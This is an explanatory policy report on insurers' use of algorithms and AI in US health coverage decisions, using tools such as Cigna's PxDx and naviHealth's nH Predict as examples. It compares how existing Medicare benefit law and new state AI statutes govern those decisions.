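# Regulating algorithmic health coverage decisions: existing benefit law compared with new AI statutes

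## How health coverage decisions are made and where algorithms enter

In the United States, a doctor orders care, but an insurer, an employer's health plan or a public program separately decides whether to pay for it and for how long. This is called a *coverage decision*. Plans make millions of these decisions and have long used software to help. A *coverage algorithm* is software that predicts, scores, sorts or recommends coverage decisions. Some use machine learning, which derives patterns from past data, and others follow a fixed list of rules.

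Since 2023, news investigations and lawsuits over wrongful denials have drawn lawmakers' attention to coverage algorithms. Federal regulators first applied the rules that already governed coverage. Several states then added AI requirements to their insurance laws, while Colorado and the European Union passed AI laws that cover many sectors. How well each approach suits coverage decisions depends largely on how plans make those decisions and what the software contributes.

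### From the hospital to the appeal

Ruth Alder, an invented patient, is 85, lives alone and has broken her hip. After surgery, her hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home whose staff provide daily nursing and therapy. Alder has Medicare, the federal health program for people over 65 and some people with disabilities, through *Medicare Advantage*, in which Medicare pays private plans to provide its benefits. In *traditional Medicare*, the program pays hospitals and doctors directly. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (*CMS*) runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people with low incomes.

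Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay, according to a STAT investigation (Ross and Herman, 2023). Alder's plan wants to check first, so the hospital sends it a request. A check that a patient must pass before care begins is called *prior authorization*. Plans also check care during treatment (concurrent review) and after the bill arrives (claims review). Any of these checks is usually called *utilization review* when it concerns *medical necessity*, the standard that care must be reasonable and needed for the patient's condition. State and federal definitions vary somewhat, according to KFF's issue brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

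The plan's staff compare the request with their criteria. For a nursing facility, the main criterion is a daily need for skilled care. Some needs count as skilled care almost automatically, such as intravenous medication, which CMS treats as a skilled service. Suppose the plan approves the admission. Its contractor also runs a program that forecasts an 18-day stay for Alder, and the contractor's staff schedule their next reviews around day 18.

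At naviHealth, the company behind the best-known forecasting tool, a case manager assembled the records, ran the forecast and recommended more days or a denial. A physician then made the final decision. Former employees told Ross and Herman that managers pressed them to follow the forecast, while the company describes the forecast as a guide.

On day 16, Alder receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which tells her that payment will stop on day 18. The plan must deliver the notice at least two calendar days before coverage ends, and a fast appeal is usually due by noon the day before, according to a patient guide from Sadie Mays, a nursing facility. Her appeal goes to a quality improvement organization, an outside body that reviews these disputes for Medicare. She gets the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, which gives the specific reasons for ending payment, only if she appeals, according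 to CMS's page *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*. She therefore has about a day to decide whether to appeal, without having seen the detailed reasons.

If the organization sides with the plan, the patient can ask for a second review and later go before a judge. If she wins, the plan can still send another notice. Since January 2025, a plan that does so must explain what changed in her condition, according to *Webinar Questions and Answers* from Acentra Health, one of the organizations that review these appeals.

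An appeal can take longer than the care it concerns. Dolores Millam, one of the patients in Ross and Herman's reporting, broke her leg in 2020. Her insurer's software forecast a 15-day stay, and the insurer ended payment a couple of days after the forecast date, while she still could not put weight on the leg. She lost her first two appeals. By the time a judge ruled for her in late November, she had spent nearly three months in the facility and her bill had reached almost $40,000.

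### Who writes and enforces the rules

Alder's rights come from Medicare law. A neighbor with the same fracture but different coverage would have different rights, and might have to complain to a state government instead of the federal one. The table below, based on KFF's account, shows who is responsible for what.

| Type of coverage | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Medicare | Congress and CMS | CMS and its contractors |
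| Medicare Advantage | Congress and CMS | CMS; outside reviewers and judges hear appeals |
| Medicaid managed care (private plans that deliver Medicaid benefits for a state) | CMS sets minimum rules; states add more through their contracts with plans | State Medicaid agencies; CMS reviews the contracts |
| State-regulated insurance (policies that people or employers buy from an insurer) | State legislatures and insurance departments, above a federal minimum | State insurance departments; independent reviewers hear appeals |
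| Self-funded employer plans (the employer bears the cost of claims) | Congress and the Department of Labor | Department of Labor; enrollees can also sue |

The last row matters because most workers with employer coverage are in a *self-funded plan*. The federal statute for those plans, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (*ERISA*), displaces most state insurance law, which lawyers call *preemption*. KFF expects ERISA to displace state AI rules on claims review too.

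### Matching codes: Cigna's PxDx

Every claim that a doctor submits carries a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis. More than a decade ago Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, built a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", around a list that pairs the two. The software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the procedure medically necessary. It automatically approves claims that match and sends the rest to the company's medical directors, who are doctors on Cigna's staff. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica, an investigative news organization, that they signed denials of these claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

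Cigna rejects that account. It says that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, runs only after treatment, and pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. ProPublica obtained company documents that record more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022. Both figures could be right if the software checked about five million claims in those months, since 6% of five million is 300,000.

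One of the patients denied coverage was Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay after its PxDx system compared two codes, neither of which contained the doctor's reason for ordering the test. On appeal, Cigna argued that he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary.

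The medical judgment in such a system lies mostly in the list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test that it had until then paid for without review. Staff estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added the test. None of this requires AI, and Cigna (2023) says that PxDx is software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". A fixed procedure for sorting claims is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is reasonable to say that PxDx is not AI, so a statute limited to systems that learn from data would miss it.

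### Forecasting a stay: naviHealth's nH Predict

Alder's 18 days would come from a tool like nH Predict. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, runs it for UnitedHealth's own Medicare Advantage plans and has also worked for other insurers, including Humana. Staff enter the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age, living situation and physical function, and the software looks for similar people in a database of past patients. MedCity News (2018) reported that the database held 4 million records, collected since the mid-1990s, and Ross and Herman reported 6 million in 2023. The tool uses the matches to produce a six-page report with the patient's expected mobility and cognitive capacity, therapy hours, length of stay and target discharge date. Staff run the tool once while the patient is in the hospital and again on arrival at the nursing facility.

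Suppose the five past patients most like Alder stayed 9, 12, 15, 22 and 32 days. The average is 18 days, but two of the five stayed longer, one of them by two weeks. Ross and Herman report that the projected stay is based on an average of this kind. A plan that stops payment at the average will therefore cut off many people who recover more slowly than their matches. Even an excellent forecast would not settle Alder's case, because coverage depends on whether she needs daily skilled care on day 18, not on how long similar patients stayed.

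nH Predict forecast that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care, and her plan stopped paying on day 17. According to medical notes from that time, she could not dress herself, get to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the plan's decision "at best, speculative".

The tool's overall accuracy is unknown outside the company. naviHealth has published no study of its performance and has not disclosed which patients are in the database. naviHealth describes nH Predict as a care-support tool, and told STAT that it does not use it to make coverage decisions. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege the opposite in their *Amended Complaint* (2024). Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the forecast was useful for understanding a patient's likely needs, but they objected to how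 managers applied it.

### Language models that read the record

PxDx works on codes and nH Predict on a short list of characteristics, but the information that decides a contested case is often in free text, such as a therapist's note that the patient cannot yet climb stairs. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can process that text. In a typical design, the software pulls the relevant passages from the medical record, retrieves the plan's criteria for the service, compares the two point by point, and drafts a recommendation or a letter. Vendors already sell such tools to insurers, according to *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief.

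The model may overlook the therapist's note or cite one that does not exist. Researchers have proposed designs that limit the harm from such errors. In *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026), the model receives only the case documentation, the billed item and the requirements of the applicable rule, and it must quote a passage verbatim as evidence for its verdict. If no valid passage supports the verdict, the system rejects it and marks the basis for a decision as incomplete. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), the model instead turns the text of a coverage policy into explicit rules, for instance that a live video visit with a patient at home counts as covered virtual care. Ordinary software can then apply the rules, and a person can read them.

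Running the whole review is much harder than checking one criterion. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 75 tasks in a simulated set of healthcare offices with 20 software applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. In the insurer's tasks, an agent had to take in a request, check the plan's policy, pass the case through nurse and physician review and issue a decision. The best agent completed 28% of all tasks and 41.3% of the insurer's. These results date from May 2026 and developers have released newer models since, so they are weak evidence of what the best agents can do now.

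Hospitals also use AI to request approval from insurers. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, reported in December that Humana and the Louisiana health system Ochsner are testing AI inside Ochsner's medical records to largely automate these requests.

### Software that approves and software that can lead to a denial

The consequences of a software error usually matter more to patients than the technique the software uses. When a tool can only approve a request or pass it to a person, the plan pays for any wrong approvals, but errors by a tool that can lead to a denial can leave patients without care or paying for it themselves. In *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, one insurer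 said its model would either approve a request or send it to normal human review.

Mello and colleagues consider clear approvals well suited to automation because plans approve most prior authorization requests. They want the closest scrutiny for tools that could wrongly indicate that a request should be denied. They also want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-written summary and denial recommendation.

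Sorting real tools into the two groups takes care. PxDx approves most claims for payment and uses the same lookup to mark the rest for denial. A forecast of 18 days supports Alder's admission but also sets the date on which her coverage comes into doubt. Even an approve-only tool leaves some requests unapproved, and a hurried reviewer may hold that against them.

### How common the tools are

The most widely quoted figure on insurers' use of AI, 84%, comes from the same NAIC survey, which 16 states sent out in October 2024. Of the 93 companies that responded, 78 used AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance operations. These uses include marketing and fraud detection, so the figure does not measure AI in coverage decisions. The survey's definition of AI also excluded standard algorithms that follow predetermined rules, which leaves out software like PxDx. The survey asked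 about major medical and student policies, so it does not show what the same companies do in Medicare Advantage or when they administer self-funded plans.

Three percentages are in circulation for AI use in prior authorization, all apparently from the same survey answers. Eighteen of the 93 companies, or 19%, said they already had AI in production for it. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) reports 29%, which matches those 18 companies if companies with no plans to use AI for prior authorization are excluded from the total. Mello and colleagues give 37%, which matches the 18 companies plus another 16 that expected to start within a year. Their figures of 44% for claims decisions and 56% for utilization management fit the same pattern, so all three of their percentages look more like near-term forecasts than counts of current users.

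Far more insurers report using or considering AI to approve prior authorizations than to deny them. Among the 76 companies that sell individual policies, 52 (68%) were using, planning or exploring AI for approvals, and 29 of them had it in production. Nine (12%) were doing so for denials, and four of them had it in production. The 29 seems inconsistent with the 18 above, and the report does not reconcile them. The figures rely on what insurers told their regulators, and a company whose software flags a case for a doctor to deny could fairly answer that it does not use AI for denials.

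Public programs provide less information. Staff of the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress, use a broader definition than the NAIC's. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (Rogers and Jones, 2026) counts any tool, including algorithms, that supplements or replaces human action or decisions. MACPAC describes growing use by Medicaid payers and limited transparency about how the tools reach decisions. Use will probably keep growing, because executives of nearly every major health insurer told Wall Street analysts in 2026 that AI in coverage decisions would save them money, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*.

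### What a law can target

A legislature that wants to prevent a wrongful denial in Alder's case can regulate the decision, the insurer's use of software, or AI systems in general.

*Existing benefit law* regulates the decision through rules on what a plan must cover, how it must decide and how patients can appeal. These rules require Alder's plan to assess her individual condition, warn her before payment stops and answer her appeal, whether the 18 days came from a neural network or a nurse's rule of thumb.

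An *AI clause* is a provision in insurance law that names AI, algorithms or automated systems and sets duties for insurers' use of them. Illinois, for example, lets only a "clinical peer" deny care on grounds of medical necessity and forbids insurers to rely solely on an automated process. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect reviewers' automated systems at any time.

A *cross-sector AI law*, which some writers call horizontal regulation, covers AI or automated decisions in many fields, so health insurance falls under the same statute as areas such as hiring or lending. Colorado took this approach by amending its general consumer protection law.

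Definitions matter far more in the last two approaches than in the first. Benefit law applies to a PxDx denial whether or not PxDx counts as AI, but an AI clause applies only if its wording covers fixed rules. The Illinois phrase "algorithmic automated process" seems to cover them, while a statute that defines AI by its capacity to learn would not cover Cigna's list.

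## The case for applying existing benefit law to algorithms

The simplest response to a wrongful algorithmic denial is to apply the law that already makes the denial wrongful. On this view, a patient who meets the conditions for a benefit has a right to it, and a plan that refuses it wrongs her in the same way whether or not it used an algorithm. The legal test should therefore be whether the decision was correct, and the plan should be held responsible if it was not. CMS took this approach to Medicare Advantage in a 2023 rule and a 2024 memo, and many state insurance regulators have issued similar guidance.

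### Judging the decision

Frances Walter's plan stopped paying at the end of the stay its software had predicted. She could use her medical notes to argue that she still needed skilled care, without having to show that the software was inaccurate. If the law had made her case depend on the tool, she would have needed the company's data and an expert to interpret it, and she would probably have had to argue about whether the tool counted as AI.

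Benefit law is also harder to evade because it judges the decision itself. If a plan's duties apply only when it uses AI, the plan can avoid them by using a fixed list of codes to make the same denials. Under benefit law it gains nothing by switching, and it cannot pass responsibility to the vendor, because the plan owes the benefit. The same law covers denials that may not have involved AI. KFF describes a Department of Labor case against a large claims administrator that allegedly denied claims automatically and in bulk, without assessing medical necessity individually. The settlement created a fund to compensate enrollees, and nobody had to establish what kind of software was involved.

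Harmless uses of software need no special permission under this approach. For example, a plan could use a forecast to order a wheelchair ramp in good time, since doing so denies no one a benefit.

The argument depends on the benefit being defined precisely enough for a reviewer to tell a right decision from a wrong one, and on someone reviewing the decision. Medicare meets the first condition better than most coverage does, because federal law defines the benefit and a plan cannot narrow it by contract. The argument is weaker on the second condition, because benefit law is mostly enforced after a denial, when a patient appeals or an auditor examines the file.

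### Rules of thumb and the Jimmo settlement

Medicare faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. In the 1980s, its contractors used informal presumptions to decide whether nursing home patients qualified for physical therapy. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1986), a federal court in Connecticut held that Medicare could not deny coverage based on such "rules of thumb", which ignored the individual patient's condition.

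In the home health chapter of the Medicare Benefit Policy Manual, CMS instructs the contractors that process claims to assess each patient's individual needs. It considers it inappropriate to deny coverage based on numerical screens, diagnostic screens or norms for a particular treatment. A flat 17-day limit for shoulder fractures would be a numerical screen.

A later case, *Jimmo v. Sebelius*, concerned a different shortcut. Medicare's contractors had been refusing to cover skilled care for people who were unlikely to get better, a practice the patients' lawyers called the "improvement standard". Glenda Jimmo, a Vermont woman who was blind and had lost part of a leg to diabetes, was among the patients who sued. In a settlement that a federal court approved in January 2013, CMS agreed to revise its manuals to make clear that coverage depends on the need for skilled care. A patient may need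 a nurse or therapist to maintain her condition or slow its decline. This matters for length-of-stay forecasts because a patient may still need skilled care after the date when similar patients stopped improving.

CMS maintained that the settlement only clarified existing policy, but in 2016 the same court found that CMS had not done enough to explain the standard to contractors and providers, and ordered further steps. People who make coverage decisions can keep applying an old rule for years after the new one is clearly written.

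### What the 2023 rule requires

CMS published its rule, CMS-4201-F, in the Federal Register in April 2023, and it has applied to Medicare Advantage coverage since January 1, 2024. Much of its content was older. In 2000, CMS had told plans that they must cover traditional Medicare's benefits on the same conditions as that program, and its manual for plans already listed the patient's history and doctor's recommendations among the things to consider. But in 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported that plans had denied some requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The inspector general also found CMS's guidance too vague to settle whether plans could apply their own stricter criteria.

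CMS responded by moving the requirements into regulation. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2024) calls this an upgrade because the requirements now have the force of a regulation, while manual instructions can appear suddenly and without public comment.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a plan today receives a forecast of 17 days for a patient much like Walter. She is 85 and leaving the hospital with a shattered shoulder, and her doctor has ordered care in a skilled nursing facility.

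Under 42 CFR 422.101(b)(2), a Medicare Advantage plan must apply traditional Medicare's conditions for nursing home coverage. Broadly, a patient qualifies if she needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only a facility can provide. If she does, the plan cannot use a software prediction of quick recovery as grounds to refuse the admission and send her home with visiting nurses. CMS gave a nearly identical example in the Federal Register. The plan may still tell her about home care, and cover it if she prefers it.

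Insurers objected that the rule would stop them from steering patients to equivalent, cheaper care. One commenter argued that traditional Medicare's payment rules encourage facilities to prolong stays regardless of what the patient needs. That is a fair reason for a plan to look closely at long stays, and a forecast can help it find them. Plans can still review those stays under the rule, but they can no longer end them using criteria stricter than Medicare's.

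Medicare's criteria are sometimes too general to decide a case, and 422.101(b)(6) sets out when a plan may add its own:

- reviewers need more specific criteria to apply a general Medicare provision consistently;
- a national or local Medicare coverage policy explicitly leaves room for cases it does not list, as the national policy on MRI scans does;
- Medicare has no criteria for the service at all.

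In the first situation, the plan must also show that the clinical benefits of its added criteria are highly likely to outweigh the harms, including harm from delayed care. In all three situations, it must publish the criteria, a summary of the evidence, the sources and its reasoning. The evidence must come from widely used treatment guidelines or strong published research, such as large randomized trials. CMS rejects unpublished evidence and evidence that comes only from a plan's internal analyses.

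A plan that treats day 17 as the end of coverage has in effect adopted a criterion that Medicare's nursing home regulations do not contain. The plan might reply that "daily skilled care" is a general provision that needs interpretation, and CMS does accept internal criteria for care after a hospital stay where (b)(6) allows them. But the plan would then have to publish the criterion and support it with public evidence, and a private database of past patients would not be enough.

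CMS took the same position on InterQual and MCG, two commercial sets of clinical criteria that many plans buy. Some commenters wanted CMS to ban such products, and others wanted it not to restrict them. CMS prohibited plans from relying on them in isolation and said that plans must meet all their duties even when the criteria are proprietary. It also said that it may examine the evidence in a vendor's tool when it reviews a plan's decisions. That power belongs to CMS, so it does not help a patient who wants to see how a forecast was produced.

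Section 422.101(c) bears most directly on forecasts. It requires a plan to base each medical necessity decision on the permitted coverage criteria, whether the care is reasonable and necessary, and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes, and to involve its medical director where appropriate. In its commentary on the rule, CMS contrasted such a decision with "using an algorithm or software that doesn't account for an individual's circumstances".

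The better reading of 422.101(c) is that a forecast can never be the whole assessment, however many personal details go into it. A plan could argue that a 17-day forecast accounts for the patient's individual circumstances, because it starts from her own details and so is far more individual than a flat limit for shoulder fractures. But the number 17 still comes from how long other patients stayed, and it can't reflect anything that happened after staff entered her details, such as a fall or a slow-healing joint.

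Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, 422.566(d) requires review by a physician or other appropriate professional with expertise in the relevant field. For the shoulder patient, that means someone who knows about nursing home care and rehabilitation after a fracture. The forecast does not meet this requirement, and neither does a case manager who lacks the expertise. Commenters complained that plans' medical directors often decide without up-to-date patient data, and they asked CMS to give directors direct access to all relevant information and require them to review it. CMS declined, reasoning that 422.101(c) already obliges the plan to use the clinical record.

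A plan's approval of a course of treatment must also remain valid for as long as the treatment is medically necessary. A plan that has approved care in advance cannot later refuse to pay because the care was not medically necessary, unless there is good cause or evidence of fraud. So if the plan approves the admission and lets payment lapse on day 17 without reassessing the patient, it probably breaks the rule on approvals as well as the one on individual circumstances.

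### What CMS told plans about algorithms

The rule's text does not mention algorithms. In February 2024, CMS sent plans a memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, which answered 14 questions about the rule, including whether plans could still use algorithms or AI in coverage decisions.

CMS answered that plans could use algorithms, as long as the plan ensures the tool complies with every rule on coverage decisions. It described algorithms as including simple chains of if-then statements as well as predictive models, so the answer covers tools built like PxDx and tools built like nH Predict. Norton Rose Fulbright, a law firm, read the memo as permissive about the technology but strict about who is responsible.

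Under the memo, software may help predict the length of a nursing home stay, but the prediction alone cannot justify ending payment. The patient must no longer need that level of care when the services end, and the plan can establish this only by reassessing her before issuing the termination notice. CMS applied the same reasoning to hospital admissions, which a plan cannot deny or downgrade to outpatient observation based on an algorithm alone.

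Because plans must give two days' notice, a plan that stops payment on day 17 has to decide by about day 15. Every termination therefore involves a short forecast that the patient will be ready two days later. The memo requires the plan to start that forecast from an examination of the patient, not from a number the software produced at admission.

If a patient appeals through the fast process, the plan bears the burden of proof and must explain specifically why the care is no longer necessary or covered. Citing a software prediction of 17 days would not meet this requirement.

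The memo also addresses criteria that change without anyone deciding to change them. CMS reasoned that published criteria are static, so a plan cannot use AI to shift them over time or to apply unpublished ones. The five past patients in Ruth Alder's example illustrate the risk. They stayed 9, 12, 15, 22 and 32 days, an average of 18. If their plan had stopped payment at day 18 and the last two had left then, the database would record stays of 9, 12, 15, 18 and 18 days, and the next patient's forecast would be 14.4 days, although nobody's medical needs had changed. It is not publicly known whether any real tool has drifted in this way.

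The memo is less strict about bias. CMS reminded plans that federal law forbids discrimination in health programs, but said only that they *should* check a tool for bias before using it.

The table applies these provisions to the patient with the 17-day forecast.

| What the plan does with the forecast | Lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for discharge and arranges help at home | Yes | CMS allows software to help predict a stay |
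| Schedules a review of her condition for day 14 | Yes | The plan may review care while it continues |
| Refuses the facility and offers home care instead | No, if she meets Medicare's conditions for the facility | 422.101(b)(2) and (c) |
| Ends payment on day 17 without reassessing her | No | 422.101(c) |
| Has a physician sign a denial that rests on the forecast | No | A qualified reviewer satisfies 422.566(d), but the decision still fails 422.101(c) |
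| Reassesses her, finds that she no longer needs daily skilled care, and ends payment | Yes | Her condition is the reason |
| Reassesses her, finds a borderline case, and lets the forecast tip it | Unclear | CMS ruled out the forecast "alone" |

Existing law helps least with the case in the last row. A reviewer who has read the notes and is still unsure may rely on the forecast, but the denial letter will mention only the notes. Neither the patient nor an auditor could easily tell that the forecast influenced the decision.

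### The state versions

State insurance regulators have also applied existing law to the use of AI by the insurers they oversee. In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on the subject, which each state's regulator can issue under its existing powers. By early April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it, according to KFF.

The bulletin covers all state-regulated insurance, including car and home insurance, at every stage from product design to claims payment. Its central point is that decisions affecting consumers must comply with existing insurance law, such as the rules against unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination, even when an AI system makes or supports them. It also asks insurers to adopt written policies on their use of AI and controls against harmful outcomes. Regulators can ask how an insurer or its vendor developed a system, how well the system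 performs, and how it has been tested and audited.

The bulletin's duty not to treat claimants unfairly applies to any tool, but its expectations about policies, controls and testing apply to AI systems. Those expectations therefore depend on how AI is defined, which brings back some of the difficulty that the benefit-law approach is meant to avoid. If a state-regulated insurer received the 17-day forecast, the bulletin would help the regulator find out how the forecasting tool works and how the insurer supervises it. Whether the insurer could stop paying on day 17 would still depend on the policy and the state's utilization review law. Both vary by state, and states have no equivalent of traditional Medicare's single set of conditions.

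In a 2024 advisory, the Massachusetts attorney general explained how the state's existing consumer protection, civil rights and data privacy laws apply to those who develop, supply or use AI. Consumer protection law can apply to conduct that coverage rules miss, such as an insurer telling customers that doctors review each case individually when software decides them. It is less useful in a dispute over a single stay, because a ban on unfair or deceptive practices does not define how much nursing care a patient should get.

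Bulletins and advisories like these are quick and cheap to issue. In them, the issuing office mostly tells companies how it interprets existing law, and a court could disagree.

### Are FAQs weak law?

A plan facing a penalty could also argue that CMS's FAQ memo is not binding, because CMS issued it without notice and public comment. Medicare law requires that process before CMS establishes or changes a substantive legal standard on benefits or payment, and the Supreme Court enforced the requirement in *Azar v. Allina Health Services* (2019).

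The objection can be tested by setting the FAQ aside, since its most important parts rest on the regulation itself. DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations* (2024) observes that much of the FAQ repeats CMS's earlier commentary. Section 422.101(c) requires a plan to consider the patient's history, her doctor's recommendations and her notes, so a denial based only on a forecast breaks the regulation with or without the FAQ. So does a denial based on unpublished internal criteria. The duty to reassess the patient before the notice is a strong inference from the regulation, since a plan can hardly decide on her present condition without checking it.

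Other parts have weaker legal support. The regulation requires a plan to publish its internal criteria, but that requirement does not prevent the plan from revising them and publishing the new version. The statement that AI cannot shift criteria is therefore safe for unpublished changes but doubtful beyond that. The advice to test tools for bias has the least support in the coverage rules, as it is phrased as a recommendation and relies on general civil rights law.

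CMS has strong enforcement powers compared with those most state regulators can use against a single algorithmic tool or vendor. It can respond to violations with warning letters, corrective action plans, fines, and limits on a plan's enrollment or marketing. CMS said that its 2024 audits would cover plans serving about 88% of Medicare Advantage enrollees and that physicians would review a selection of denied requests. But CMS has discretion over these powers and could use them less without any rulemaking.

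### Benefits and payment disputes outside the rules

Most of these protections tie plans to traditional Medicare, so they are weaker where traditional Medicare has no coverage criteria. CMS acknowledged in the FAQ that this is the case for supplemental benefits, such as dental care or hearing aids, which many Medicare Advantage plans offer. A plan can use prior authorization for these benefits only to check that the care is clinically appropriate, but it largely decides for itself what that means. The 2023 rule also still lets plans, under separate conditions, require patients to try one drug before another when doctors administer the drugs. In April 2026 CMS proposed a further rule on prior authorization that extends to drugs.

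The other gap is payment. Federal law forbids CMS to interfere in the prices that plans and their contracted providers agree on, so the rule does not govern how much a plan pays a nursing home in its network. The rule also does not control which claims a plan reviews. Traditional Medicare's contractors generally do not focus their reviews on hospital stays that last past two midnights after admission, but CMS confirmed that plans need not follow that practice. A plan may therefore use an algorithm to choose which stays to challenge, and a provider that faces constant reviews has few grounds for complaint under these rules.

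According to CMS, some plans went further and described their refusals to pay hospitals as "payment" reviews rather than coverage decisions. CMS rejected this in the FAQ. If a plan refuses to pay for inpatient care because it thinks outpatient care would have been enough, it has made a coverage decision, whatever label it uses, and a qualified professional must review that decision before the plan issues it. CMS put part of this position into a rule in April 2025. According to AHA (2025), the American Hospital Association's summary of the rule, CMS closed loopholes in the appeals process by defining which decisions patients can appeal, and required plans to honor medical necessity decisions they had already made in prior authorization.

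CMS's rule and memo apply only to Medicare Advantage. Whiteford, Taylor & Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations*, another law firm's analysis, notes that CMS would have to issue further guidance before similar limits applied to Medicaid managed care. Medicaid rules already require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make denial decisions, KFF notes, but they do not address AI. For employer plans, federal law requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when software does part of the review.

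### Changes since 2024

CMS has not repealed the 2023 coverage criteria, but it has added little to them. The April 2025 rule left out several proposals that would have tightened them. The Society of Gynecologic Oncology's *MA Part D Plan Year 2026 final rule summary* (2025) lists among the omitted proposals a clearer definition of internal coverage criteria and better public access to those criteria. CMS (2025) said it might return to some of the provisions it did not finalize, but it also dropped a proposed set of AI guardrails.

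Some of the missing definitions matter in practice. In CMS's *Response to comments (60-day)*, on a proposal to collect plans' internal criteria, one commenter cited Medicare policies that leave unclear whether a plan may add its own criteria. CMS said it would expect plans to report criteria from vendors such as MCG and InterQual. Under the draft instructions, plans would give each criterion an identifier, state which of the three permitted grounds it relies on and, where it interprets a Medicare rule, quote the rule. If CMS collects this information, auditors will find it much easier to spot a hidden limit on days of care.

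The April 2026 rule reduced oversight in one respect. CMS's fact sheet, *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026), lists no change to the 2023 coverage criteria. But the rule no longer requires each plan's utilization management committee to include a health equity expert and publish an annual analysis of how the plan's policies affect different groups. CMS presents this as a cut in red tape. The American Physical Therapy Association objects in *CMS Finalizes 2027 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2026) that dropping a required report on prior authorization further reduces already limited oversight. The analysis was one of the few ways for outsiders to notice an algorithm that denies care to some groups more than others.

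CMS proposed another large set of Medicare Advantage changes on November 20, 2026 (Minemyer, 2026, *CMS issues Medicare Advantage proposals aimed at boosting competition*). They include changes to coverage, with separate timelines for 2028, 2029 and 2030, according to *CMS proposes Medicare Advantage food and coverage changes* (2026). Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*, considers litigation almost certain. The proposals are open for public comment and do not take effect until CMS adopts a final rule, so a plan that receives a 17-day forecast in December 2026 still has to follow the 2023 criteria.

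## The case for writing AI duties into insurance law

An appeal under benefit law can reverse a bad decision, but it reveals little about the software behind the decision or about other patients whose cases the software processed. Most general coverage rules do not make insurers test their software, disclose where they use it or open it to inspection. The argument for AI clauses is that regulators need these requirements to find faulty software before thousands of patients have to appeal.

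The case for AI duties is strongest for borderline claims in which an unsure reviewer lets a software forecast decide the outcome without mentioning it in the denial letter. Benefit law handles these claims worst. An inspector who could see what the software showed reviewers, and how often they departed from it, might notice this pattern across hundreds of files.

The NAIC's model bulletin partly addresses this by warning insurers that regulators may ask how they test and audit their systems. But the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) notes that bulletins are not enforceable as law. Insurers have resisted going further, and industry representatives called draft AI legislation premature when a national council of state insurance legislators considered it in 2025. State lawmakers have mostly disagreed, often by wide margins. Washington's 2026 law passed the state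 Senate 49 to 0 and the House 94 to 0. By mid-2026, more than a dozen states had rules on AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

### What the statutes require

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the model for several later laws. Suppose a California insurer uses an 18-day forecast for a 60-year-old with Ruth Alder's fracture. (Alder would fall outside the statute because federal rules govern Medicare Advantage.) Under the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 1120*, 2024), the insurer must ensure that the software takes account of the patient's medical history and circumstances and does not rely solely on group data. It must describe its use and oversight of the tool in written policies that anyone can request, review the tool's performance periodically, and let the state inspect it. The software may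 not deny, delay or modify care; only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) follows much of California's list, but requires a performance review at least every quarter. Insurers must also report each quarter whether they used AI, an algorithm or other software to make denials. The Texas Legislature's law is much shorter. It bans using an automated decision system to make a denial "wholly or partly" and gives the commissioner power to inspect, but it does not require testing.

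The 2026 laws vary more. Georgia's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) expressly allows AI to take part in decisions if a clinical peer participates in the review before a denial goes out. Utah's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) mainly requires insurers to notify the regulator, doctors and enrollees that they use AI. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) has the most detailed record-keeping duties. Insurers must keep audit logs and tell state agencies where in the process they use AI and whether a human must approve a denial.

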